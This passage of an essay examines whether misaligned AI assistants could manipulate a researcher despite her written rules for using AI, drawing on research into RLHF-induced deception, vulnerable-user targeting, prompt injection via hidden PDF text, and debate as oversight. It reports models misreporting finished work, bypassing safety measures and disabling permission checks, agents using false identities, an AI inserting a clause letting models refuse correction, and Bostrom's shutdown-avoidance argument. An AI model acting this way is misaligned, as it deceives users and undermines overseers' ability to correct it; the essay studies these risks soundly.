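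A slight lean of this kind would be closer to sycophancy than to a hidden political aim. An experiment like Kalla's would also not detect it, because the chatbot there argued against people's views. The Princeton team measured only answers, so its audit can't show whether the lean made anyone surer of what they already thought.

The same audit found that ChatGPT's behaviour changed between the campaign and the week after the vote. Before the election, 78 per cent of its answers to questions seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. Afterwards, none did. When participants asked whom they should have voted for, given something they cared about, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. These changes could have an innocent explanation, since advice given after an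 election can't affect the result. But a user who had learned in October which sources ChatGPT relied on would have had to check again in mid-November to discover that they had changed.

All of this concerns current systems under ordinary conditions. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that a powerful AI could target a person, their close allies, and most of the information that person sees. It also expresses doubt that the truth would win out, because people have a poor record of abandoning beliefs that many trusted or intelligent people around them hold. If the researcher's colleagues, her news and her assistant all supported the same mistaken conclusion, asking a colleague for a second opinion would not help much.

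That situation differs so much from a campaign text message that the failures Tadepalli describes provide little evidence about it. But the essay assumes that the AI already has wide access to the people and information around its target. Its argument supports the view that a system with such access would be dangerous, and leaves open whether an assistant in a single chat window would be dangerous too.

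### The covert experiment on Reddit

In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich provided some evidence about AI persuasion among people who did not know they were in an experiment. They ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly acknowledge replies that change their minds. According to Linch, the accounts were better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users.

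The researchers did this without the consent of the people they were trying to persuade. Their accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. People who had come to discuss their opinions in good faith were responding to made-up personal experiences. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash, and its figures have not been peer reviewed.

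If the figures are roughly right, they weaken the claim that AI persuades people only in artificial conditions. These were real users discussing subjects they had chosen, and they could leave at any time. Linch thinks being unethical made the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for harmful persuasion would probably lie too.

But users of r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and promised to consider them, which removes the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli think matters most. A high percentile also measures only how the accounts did relative to other commenters. If most comments change nobody's mind, an account could outperform nearly everyone and still fail most of the time.

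Linch contrasts the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of discussion. GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of the human ones. The difference may not be due to the lies, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the forum's users reported whether their own views had changed. An honest AI account on the same forum would have been a better comparison.

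The invented identities matter more for the researcher's case than the percentile does. People often give weight to testimony because they have no other access to the experience it describes, and a reader cannot check a stranger's account of an assault. Her own assistant would gain little by claiming to be a tenant facing eviction, because she knows it is an AI. That knowledge would not protect her if the assistant could also write to her through other accounts.

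### Average effects and rare severe ones

An average can be very small even when a few people suffer serious harm. Suppose months of conversation with a chatbot led one user in 10,000 into a severe delusion and shifted that person's beliefs by three standard deviations. The average shift across all users would be 0.0003 standard deviations, about a hundredth of the effect that Kalla measured. At that rate, 100 million users would include 10,000 such people, but a group of 1,050 would have only a one-in-ten chance of including any.

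Kalla's result therefore can't settle how much danger comes from AI psychosis, which GPAI Policy Lab associates with long, isolated sessions. His experiment measured attitudes to an economic policy. A person's view of that policy might stay the same even as they came to believe that a chatbot had chosen them for a secret mission.

It is hard to tell from individual cases whether chatbot use contributes to delusions. Some people in any large population develop delusions, so many of the hundreds of millions who use chatbots would develop them anyway. Someone who is becoming ill may also withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot for longer, in which case the illness causes the heavy use. Researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots less, and establish whether the heavy use or the delusions came first.

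Still, a chatbot could plausibly make a delusion worse. A friend who hears a strange belief will usually express doubt, and may call someone for help. A sycophantic chatbot may agree and elaborate, and then agree again when the user returns with a stronger version of the belief. Each reply needs to move the person only slightly further in the direction they are already going. Kalla's chatbot did nearly the opposite, so its failure to change people's views is weak evidence that a chatbot cannot strengthen views they already hold.

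Severe delusions wouldn't by themselves show that an assistant could steer someone towards a goal of its own. Steering requires control over what the person ends up believing or doing, while repeated agreement mostly amplifies the beliefs and inclinations they already have. If the researcher mildly suspected that landlords had paid for an unfavourable study, a sycophantic assistant might help turn her suspicion into a conviction. A misaligned assistant would need more than agreement to get her to trust a bad study that she had no inclination to trust.

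## Why an AI system might manipulate the person it works for

An assistant that could get the housing researcher to trust a bad study may never try. The concession's second premise is that some capable systems would have something to gain from manipulating their users, and would act on it. They might do so because training rewarded whatever wins a user's approval, because they had an aim of their own that people might obstruct, or because someone else, such as the developer or an advertiser, had told them to steer the user.

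### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly shape an assistant's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows.

1. People rate the model's replies, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every reply would cost too much.
3. They adjust the assistant so that it more often writes replies that the reward model scores highly.

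Training on people's ratings makes whatever they liked about the replies more common, including features that have nothing to do with accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and raters approve all its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 70 + 0.4 × 30, or 82 per cent. It could raise this to 88 per cent by answering 80 per cent of questions correctly or, with no gain in accuracy, by getting raters to approve 60 per cent of its wrong answers. Training rewards both changes equally, and on hard questions, learning to sound right may be easier than learning to be right.

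In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people even when nobody intends it to. They trained small language models on two tasks, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per task. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

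For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in share of wrong answers accepted (points) |
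|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 18.3 |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. With one reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests.

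The time limits explain some of this. Most people would need more than ten minutes to read one of the passages, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's account of it. The housing researcher can spend an afternoon on a study if she needs to. But the programmers could check the work directly, and they also accepted more faulty answers than before.

In ordinary RLHF, the model usually knows nothing about its raters. If a company trains its assistant on feedback from users, the assistant can also learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small model that had already gone through safety training. They trained it on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted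 to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Others asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the harmful behaviour and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

The team then made the therapy users more realistic, so that only 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

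A calculation shows why training a model on users' approval would lead it to target vulnerable users. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises their approval by 40 points but lowers everyone else's by 40. Encouraging everyone would lower the model's average approval by 38.4 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.8. With these numbers, encouraging a user raises expected approval only if that user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. Since so few users are, the model would need a clue more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest.

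The descriptions of the simulated users often implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which gave the model a strong clue. Williams and colleagues found that the targeting persisted when they removed this clue, but the simulated users still differed in ways the model could learn. One message from a real user would usually reveal much less, though months of conversation or a product's stored memory of the user might reveal enough for a model to target them.

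Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of their trips, a failure that would be harder for a user to recognise.

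These experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. Training the model over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not make it significantly more harmful. They attribute this to unstable training, but the experiments still don't show a model learning to manipulate someone through a long plan.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it conspicuously sycophantic. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task, as the simulated booking assistant learned to do.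 That is progress on one symptom, but any training that relies on fallible ratings still creates the underlying incentive.

If an assistant manipulates the researcher to win her approval, the effects are fairly predictable. It would try to make her pleased with her draft and with its own work, and it might hide a failed search from her. It would not favour one side on rent control unless she did. An assistant that pushed her towards a conclusion she was not inclined to accept would need some other reason.

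### An aim that people could obstruct

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known argument that an AI system could have a reason to manipulate people. A system can usually achieve its aim more easily if it keeps running and nobody changes the aim, so systems with very different aims would all have a reason to avoid being shut down or retrained. People decide whether to shut down or retrain a system based on what they believe, so the system could benefit from manipulating them even if its aim had nothing to do with them.

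Whether an AI system would benefit from manipulating people depends on its chances of getting caught. Suppose a system has an aim its developer would not accept. If it behaves honestly, there is a 30 per cent chance that people will discover the aim and retrain it. Manipulation lowers that chance to 10 per cent, but adds a separate 15 per cent chance that someone will expose the manipulation and retrain the system. The system keeps its aim 70 per cent of the time if it is honest and 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent of the time, if it manipulates. If the chance of exposure were 25 per cent, a manipulative system would keep its aim only about 68 per cent of the time, and honesty would be the better strategy. A misaligned system that is better at concealment would therefore have a stronger reason to manipulate.

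The argument also requires the system to have an aim that extends beyond the conversation and stays the same across sessions. If a system aims only to write a good reply to the current message, retraining it next week doesn't interfere with that aim. Without memory of earlier sessions, Claude would need some other form of continuity to carry out a plan over months. Each new session might arrive at the same plan independently, or Claude might leave itself hints in the catalogue and log that the metacontract preserves.

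The system must also have a reason to influence this person. The housing researcher cannot retrain Claude, but she can stop using it or report strange behaviour to Anthropic. That gives a misaligned system a reason to keep her from becoming suspicious, but not to change her mind about rent control. People who test AI systems or write the rules for them would be much more useful targets, including the staff of an organisation like GPAI Policy Lab and perhaps the metacontract's author, who writes about AI.

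Evidence that current systems have aims like this is thin. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers later models, argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges it could be wrong, because models may be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make them larger.

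Bostrom's argument therefore justifies worry about future systems better than it describes present ones. It could become more relevant as companies train agents to work on long tasks without supervision, because such training rewards them for persisting towards a goal and working around obstacles. But persisting at an assigned task still falls short of having a lasting aim that the system would protect against its own developer.

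### Instructions from someone else

An assistant can manipulate its user without any aim of its own, by following a company's instructions. A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users rarely see. In the experiments with sponsored books and investment funds, chatbots received hidden instructions of this kind and largely followed them.

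Developers train their models to refuse some harmful instructions, but the models don't always refuse. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than the company's other recent models to tell users something untrue because a system prompt says to, if it judges that doing so will cause little harm. The model may not know enough to make that judgment. For example, a false statement about a housing survey's coverage might look harmless to a model that doesn't know the researcher's main conclusion depends on that coverage.

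The developer can also give the assistant a purpose that users can't see. A Hacker News commenter quotes a passage from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the passage, Anthropic limits Claude's effectiveness on requests for help with building frontier language models, and the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic disclosed the policy publicly, and its stated purpose is to avoid accelerating the developers most willing to break its terms. But someone who made such a request without having read the document could mistake deliberately weaker help for Claude's best effort. The same method would also work for a less defensible purpose that the company did not disclose.

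Outsiders can also manipulate a user through her AI assistant by hiding instructions in a web page or document, which is called prompt injection. An assistant that reads the page or document may follow the instructions as though they came from the user. The sponsor of a weak rent control study could put a line of invisible text in the PDF telling AI systems to describe the study as the strongest in the field. If the researcher's assistant followed that instruction, it would misrepresent the study even if she and Anthropic had done nothing wrong. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on one external test of such attacks, which is encouraging, but some attacks may still succeed.

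The concession covers only misaligned AIs, which leaves out an assistant that misleads its user because it perfectly obeys its developer or an advertiser. The effect on the user could be the same, and much less has to go wrong for it to happen. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments already want to influence people, and a few sentences of instructions can be enough to make a current model promote something.

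Manipulation that an AI system is instructed to carry out is in one respect easier to deal with than manipulation that comes from an aim the model acquired in training. Somebody has to write the instructions, so an employee can leak them, a court can demand them, and customers can leave when they learn of them. An aim acquired in training exists only in the model's billions of numerical settings, which nobody can yet read like a document.

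### What developers reported in 2026

The most thorough public accounts of how current models behave come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The rating was "very low" until the August risk report. Anthropic raised it because incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities had left the company less certain.

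A model that poses a low risk of catastrophe could still do a good deal of ordinary manipulation. For example, an assistant that slightly favoured one side in every summary it wrote for the housing researcher could spoil her paper. The more relevant evidence is how the model behaves towards users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved its best scores to date on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given.

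Outside checks on these claims are limited. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but focused on whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment is still low (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). His judgment is independent but relies largely on Anthropic's own findings.

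Anthropic also monitors how its staff use the models, which is less artificial than testing them in simulated scenarios. It found that in rare cases Mythos 5.1 got around safety measures, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the replies Anthropic monitored. At that rate, someone who received 50 replies a day would see, on average, fewer than one case in 200 working days. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases rather than pursuing an independent goal, and that its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

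Some of Anthropic's other findings weaken that reassurance. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In a simulated influence campaign, a version trained to be helpful but without the usual safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test now appears too easy to distinguish between strong models. The test also measures what the model can do on request, which is closer to its efficacy at manipulation than to its propensity to manipulate.

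In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests reportedly found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what it was authorised to do and on how it reported its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

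Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a fairly specific kind of deception, in which the model was less reliable than its predecessor when explaining what it had done during a task. It also sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe, but it had become better at finishing tasks. Training that rewards finished work more reliably than honest reports could produce all three changes. That is only a guess, because the public accounts give no error rates and OpenAI had not yet found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate and then train the model further to reward the right behaviour.

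An assistant with this fault could still harm the researcher, even if it did not care what she concluded about rent control. It might tell her that it had searched four databases when it had searched one, which would make her too confident that no contrary studies existed.

The UK AI Security Institute has also reported an agent that used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. This is closer to manipulation in the everyday sense than an inaccurate report of finished work is, but the agent targeted someone who was in its way, not the person it was working for.

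### Whether anyone would know

Much of this behaviour comes from contrived tests. Researchers wrote the hidden instructions in the persuasion experiments, made up the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and gave Wen and colleagues' readers only three minutes. Developers also build many of their tests to tempt a model into misbehaving. None of the published evidence shows an assistant carrying out a sustained plan against someone it was collaborating with. The reassuring results have the same limitation, because the simulated scenarios in which a model behaves well are also contrived, even when there are thousands of them.

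The usual reply is that people would seldom report successful manipulation, because they wouldn't know it had happened. How much this matters depends on how likely a real case is to come to light. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent estimate that some current assistant secretly steers the people it works with. If there was a 90 per cent chance that such steering would have led to a public report, the absence of one should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

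Under-reporting can therefore make the lack of known cases nearly worthless as reassurance, but it can't make that lack evidence of manipulation or a reason to worry more.

Many cases of manipulation may go unnoticed. Few readers reported noticing that they had been steered by the chatbot that hid its book promotions. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that researchers had planted, but it did no better than chance on models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests after training than before.

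Developers can look for manipulation without waiting for a victim to complain. They can search large numbers of conversations, read the models' written reasoning and compare replies to different users. These checks should catch lies about completed work and attempts to disable safeguards fairly often. A one-sided choice of studies would be much harder to catch, because the checker would need to know which studies the assistant had left out.

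The second premise is only that some capable systems may be disposed to manipulate their users, which is reasonable. Training models on human approval can produce misleading behaviour that nobody intended, and current models will often follow instructions to steer people. The stronger claim, that a system would deceive its collaborator for months to protect its own goal, still rests almost entirely on theory.

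A suspicious case can be hard to interpret, as an anecdote from December 2026 shows. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026), a LessWrong user, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help train a model to accept correction from its developers, even in extreme cases. Claude wrote the instructions for generating the training documents and included a clause he had not requested, which said that a model may decline to carry out changes it finds abhorrent. The experiment then failed, in that the trained model never consented to retraining it objected to, although the same technique had worked for other unintuitive beliefs.

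When Lundqvist asked Claude about the clause, Claude acknowledged adding it, said its notes recorded no reason, and suggested that it had probably copied a common formula. That may well be true, since models often reproduce familiar phrasing. But we would expect to see roughly the same thing if a model had quietly weakened an experiment designed to make models easier to correct. Lundqvist calls the evidence highly anecdotal. He found the clause because his experiment gave a result that made no sense. An omission would be harder to notice in a paper on rent control, which can leave out an important study and still read well.

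## How manipulation would defeat a person's own rules for using AI

The housing researcher will rarely get a warning as clear as Lundqvist's failed experiment, so she depends on her rules. The third premise behind the concession is that manipulation would bypass the abilities she needs to apply those rules.

How far manipulation would defeat a person's rules depends on what enforces each rule. Some rules in the metacontract and in GPAI Policy Lab's policy work only if the assistant follows them honestly, and others only if the user judges well. A few rely on something the assistant doesn't control, such as a clock, a colleague, or notes the user wrote before the conversation.

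### What enforces each rule

| Rule | Document | What enforces it | How a misaligned assistant could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label each claim as quoted, recalled or inferred | Metacontract | The assistant's good faith | Pass off an inference as a recollection |
| Decide which points are crucial and be stricter about them | Metacontract | The assistant's good faith | Treat a crucial point as minor |
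| Refuse to continue if the user is offloading the thinking | Metacontract | The assistant's good faith | Carry on whenever her laziness is useful |
| Double judgment | Metacontract | The user's judgment | Concede small points and win the important ones |
| Approve each source after opening the original | Metacontract | The user's judgment and the original text | Choose which sources she sees |
| Make value judgments without AI | Lab policy | The user's judgment | Supply the facts she judges from |
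| Watch for an assistant that always agrees | Lab policy | The user's judgment | Disagree occasionally about things that don't matter |
| Stop after 90 minutes without talking to a human | Lab policy | A clock and a colleague | Work within shorter sessions |
| Reason alone before consulting AI | Lab policy | Work done beforehand | Influence the later stages |
| Notice when a colleague can't defend their written work aloud | Lab policy | Colleagues | Make sure she knows the arguments for a one-sided conclusion |

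The rules that depend on the assistant's good faith would fail even if the assistant were no cleverer than its user, so the failure is wider than the metacontract's author concedes. A misaligned assistant that benefits when the researcher skips a check has no reason to stop her. The metacontract's log records each refusal and the reason for it, but not the times the assistant should have refused and didn't. These rules are still useful with an honest assistant, because its labels show the researcher which claims to check first.

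Capability matters much more for the rules that depend on the user's judgment. Under double judgment, for example, the user has to recognise when the assistant makes a bad argument. In *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops* (2025), AI safety researcher Alice Blair describes an informal test of this ability. Blair asked OpenAI's o3-mini-high model for deliberately deceptive arguments about machine learning. In a part of the field Blair didn't know well, the model produced an argument whose flaw Blair couldn't find, even with a hint about which step contained it. The model failed to do this in the areas Blair knew best.

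One person's test of an old model is weak evidence, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among ordinary participants. When people had little confidence in their answers, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. However, participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. The researcher's judgment should therefore protect her most on the questions she knows best, and much less when the assistant suggests a statistical method she has never used.

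The rules that rely on a clock, a colleague or earlier work are harder to defeat but cover less. An assistant can't change when 90 minutes are up, but it can leave out a study in the first five minutes. Colleagues who ask the researcher to defend her paper aloud would notice if she no longer understood it. They might not notice that it was one-sided, because she could defend it fluently from the studies she had read.

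Notes written beforehand are more useful because they show her how her view has changed. Blair suggests that before talking to an AI, people predict how their minds might change, then review their reasoning with extra care if the result falls outside those predictions. If the researcher expected to argue about construction and finds herself writing about landlords' taxes, she should look at how that happened. Blair acknowledges that an AI could still push someone towards an outcome they had predicted, and that a sufficiently advanced one could talk them out of taking their predictions seriously.

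To guard against manipulation, she would need to check the most capable models most closely, because their manipulation would be the hardest to notice. One clause of the metacontract could lead her to do the opposite. It suggests that a less capable model's work may need closer verification, which makes sense for honest mistakes.

### Forty genuine studies

Opening the original of every source is probably the metacontract's best safeguard against false claims. A manipulator could comply with it completely.

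Suppose there are forty genuine, independent studies of whether rent control reduces construction, and each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the true answer. Twenty favour "yes" and twenty favour "no", so someone who starts out 50 per cent confident in "yes" should still be at 50 per cent after reading all forty. The assistant shows the researcher ten of them, eight for "yes" and two for "no". She opens each one, confirms that the assistant has summarised it correctly, and approves all ten.

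If she takes the ten for a random sample, each "yes" study multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each "no" study divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds:

odds of "yes" = 1.5^(8 − 2) = 1.5^6 ≈ 11.4 to 1

That is a probability of about 92 per cent, up from 50. She approved no false statements, but her estimate rose because she checked whether each study was genuine and not why the assistant had chosen it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) calls this cherry-picking, and its definition requires the omitted evidence to be readily available, as it is here.

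The metacontract makes both parties responsible for keeping their catalogue complete as well as accurate, but its procedure tests only accuracy. Because the catalogue serves as the assistant's memory, even an honest model would build on the skewed selection of entries in later sessions.

Even a little suspicion changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant would show her eight "yes" studies and two "no" studies whatever the truth. A random sample would split that way about 12 per cent of the time if "yes" is true, and about 1 per cent of the time if "no" is true. Her suspicion raises these figures to about 21 and 11 per cent. The odds in favour of "yes" are then only 1.9 to 1, so she should be about 66 per cent confident in it.

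But if the assistant was honest and the sample was random, her suspicion makes her throw away much of what she could have learned. She would do better to check the selection itself, for example by taking the full list of forty from a database and using a random number generator to pick ten. If the forty studies were evenly split, she would draw five or fewer "yes" studies about 64 per cent of the time. If four-fifths of them favoured "yes", as the assistant's list suggests, this would happen less than 2 per cent of the time.

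A skewed list wouldn't prove that the assistant was misaligned, because her own question might have caused the skew. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that people tend to look for what they would expect to find if their hypothesis were true, and that search engines return results that match the query. If she asks for studies showing that rent control reduces construction, an honest assistant may return mostly those. The random check works whether the assistant or her question caused the skew, if she writes neutral search terms herself.

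She couldn't use it to find out whether she was studying the right question. Blair notes that an AI could direct someone's attention by saying more about some parts of a project, or by deliberately doing worse at certain tasks so that the person turns to other tasks. If the assistant handled eviction data clumsily and construction data well, she might sensibly decide to write about construction. She couldn't check that choice by random sampling, because she has no list of possible papers to sample from.

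### Consent, breach and self-binding

The metacontract takes the form of a contract partly to make its author's values explicit, which a written list can do. Legal contracts also rely on free consent and on someone being able to tell when a party has broken the agreement, and manipulation can undermine both.

Courts in England and many other places can set aside an agreement that one party obtained through undue influence, such as by exploiting a relationship of trust. If a client sells her house cheaply to her solicitor, she doesn't have to prove that the solicitor lied or threatened her. The solicitor generally has to show that she decided freely, usually by showing that she had independent advice.

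The researcher would be in a somewhat similar position whenever she and the assistant revised their rules. The two parties to the metacontract revise it by agreement at the end of each project, and Claude has already reworded most of its obligations. A misaligned assistant wouldn't need to break a rule if it could get her to relax it. After she had approved two hundred sources without finding an error, it might propose that she approve them in batches, which would look reasonable. She could get the equivalent of independent advice by having someone who doesn't use the assistant approve any change to the rules.

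The metacontract has a partial safeguard against informal changes. When the software condenses a long session into a summary, the assistant must reread the metacontract before acting on any permission the summary seems to grant. This should stop an offhand remark in one session from becoming a standing permission in the next, but the assistant has to apply the safeguard itself.

Breach is an even greater problem. Someone who has paid for a sofa knows whether it has arrived, but the researcher may never learn that the assistant withheld twelve studies she needed. The metacontract lets either party name a breach and demand that the other repair it, but she can't use that right against manipulation she hasn't noticed.

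The philosopher Jon Elster's work on self-binding, beginning with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), helps explain what stronger rules would require. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew stop their ears with wax so that the song wouldn't sway them, then tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. For Elster, binding oneself requires both deciding in advance and setting up something in the outside world that makes the decision harder to reverse.

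By this standard, the metacontract barely binds its user, who can stop following any clause that starts to seem pointless. The researcher could bind herself more firmly by giving a colleague her initial outline and the authority to delay submission until someone else had searched the literature. The colleague would be in much the same position as Ulysses' crew, unless the colleague had been using the assistant too. But this arrangement would also hold the researcher back when she had a good reason to change her mind, and most of her changes of mind will probably be for good reasons.

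### Giving the AI a reason to keep its word

An agreement could also work if the AI had more to gain from keeping it than from breaking it. The metacontract's idea of giving an AI a stake comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), in which the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them.

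Their argument begins with a sale. If both sides keep the deal, the buyer and the seller each gain 3 units. A seller who takes the money without delivering gains 5, as does a buyer who takes the goods without paying. Since neither can trust the other, no sale takes place and each is left with 1. If a court will punish whoever breaks the deal, breaking it yields only 2, so both do better by keeping it.

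Salib and Goldstein hope that many small trades would remove the incentive for humans and AIs to destroy each other. They don't think a mutual promise of peace would be enough, because there might be no court left to enforce it. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 units but ends all trade, while 1,667 trades worth 3 units each add up to slightly more. An AI that expected to keep trading would therefore be better off not attacking, even if it didn't care about people.

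This is a serious argument about open conflict, but little of it applies to the metacontract. No court would enforce the metacontract, and it gives Claude nothing that Claude could later lose. The person who wrote it considered giving Claude a virtual wallet but decided against it, partly because they weren't sure Claude would want one. Instead, they gave Claude the power to refuse to continue, which a misaligned assistant might not value.

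An enforceable contract would still deter manipulation only if breaches came to light. Suppose the court in the example learns of a fraction d of all breaches. A seller who defaults can then expect:

2d + 5(1 − d) = 5 − 3d

Defaulting is worth less than the 3 units from performing only if d is greater than two-thirds. In the Princeton experiment with sponsored books, about 15 per cent of the people who used the chatbot that hid its promotions reported any bias. If courts learned of breaches at that rate (d = 0.15), defaulting would be worth about 4.6 units, well above 3.

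The prospect of future trade doesn't solve this problem, because undetected manipulation doesn't end the trade. A misaligned assistant could keep whatever it gained from working with the researcher while also steering her. Whether a trade benefits both sides also depends on each side correctly judging what it gives and receives, and manipulation could distort the researcher's judgment of both. For a related reason, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs comprehensive privacy rights, since those rights could let AIs develop new capabilities out of sight.

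They also accept that the incentives would eventually disappear. An AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, or that had nothing to gain from human labour, would have no reason to cooperate. They expect this point to be far off, because even a system better than people at everything might benefit from leaving some work to them, as a busy tax lawyer may hire an accountant to prepare a return she could prepare faster herself. Even if human labour stayed valuable for a long time, that might not help the researcher, since an AI could value the labour and still have good reason to mislead the people who provided it.

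### A second model as critic

The researcher could ask a second AI system to argue against the first. AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement, called debate, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the person's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, which is the researcher's normal situation.

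In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. AI systems could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

| Help the person received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
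| None | 60% |
| One AI, which argued for the wrong answer half the time | 78% |
| Two AIs arguing for opposite answers | 88% |

In further tests with AI judges, more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. This suggests that greater persuasive power does not necessarily favour falsehood if someone equally persuasive argues for the other side.

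When people reached a wrong answer after talking to a single AI that was arguing for it, the most common reason was that they hadn't gotten the AI to provide the key quotations. The researcher has the same problem with the forty studies, because she can't ask about evidence she doesn't know exists. A second model told to argue for "no" would have a reason to find the eighteen "no" studies that the first left out.

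*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic, with weaker AI models as the judges. Debate was consistently better than consultancy. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the tasks where an article was normally hidden from the judge, judges did best when they could read it themselves. This suggests that a critic can help the researcher find missing studies, that reading the studies herself is better still, and that neither may help much when she can't follow the reasoning.

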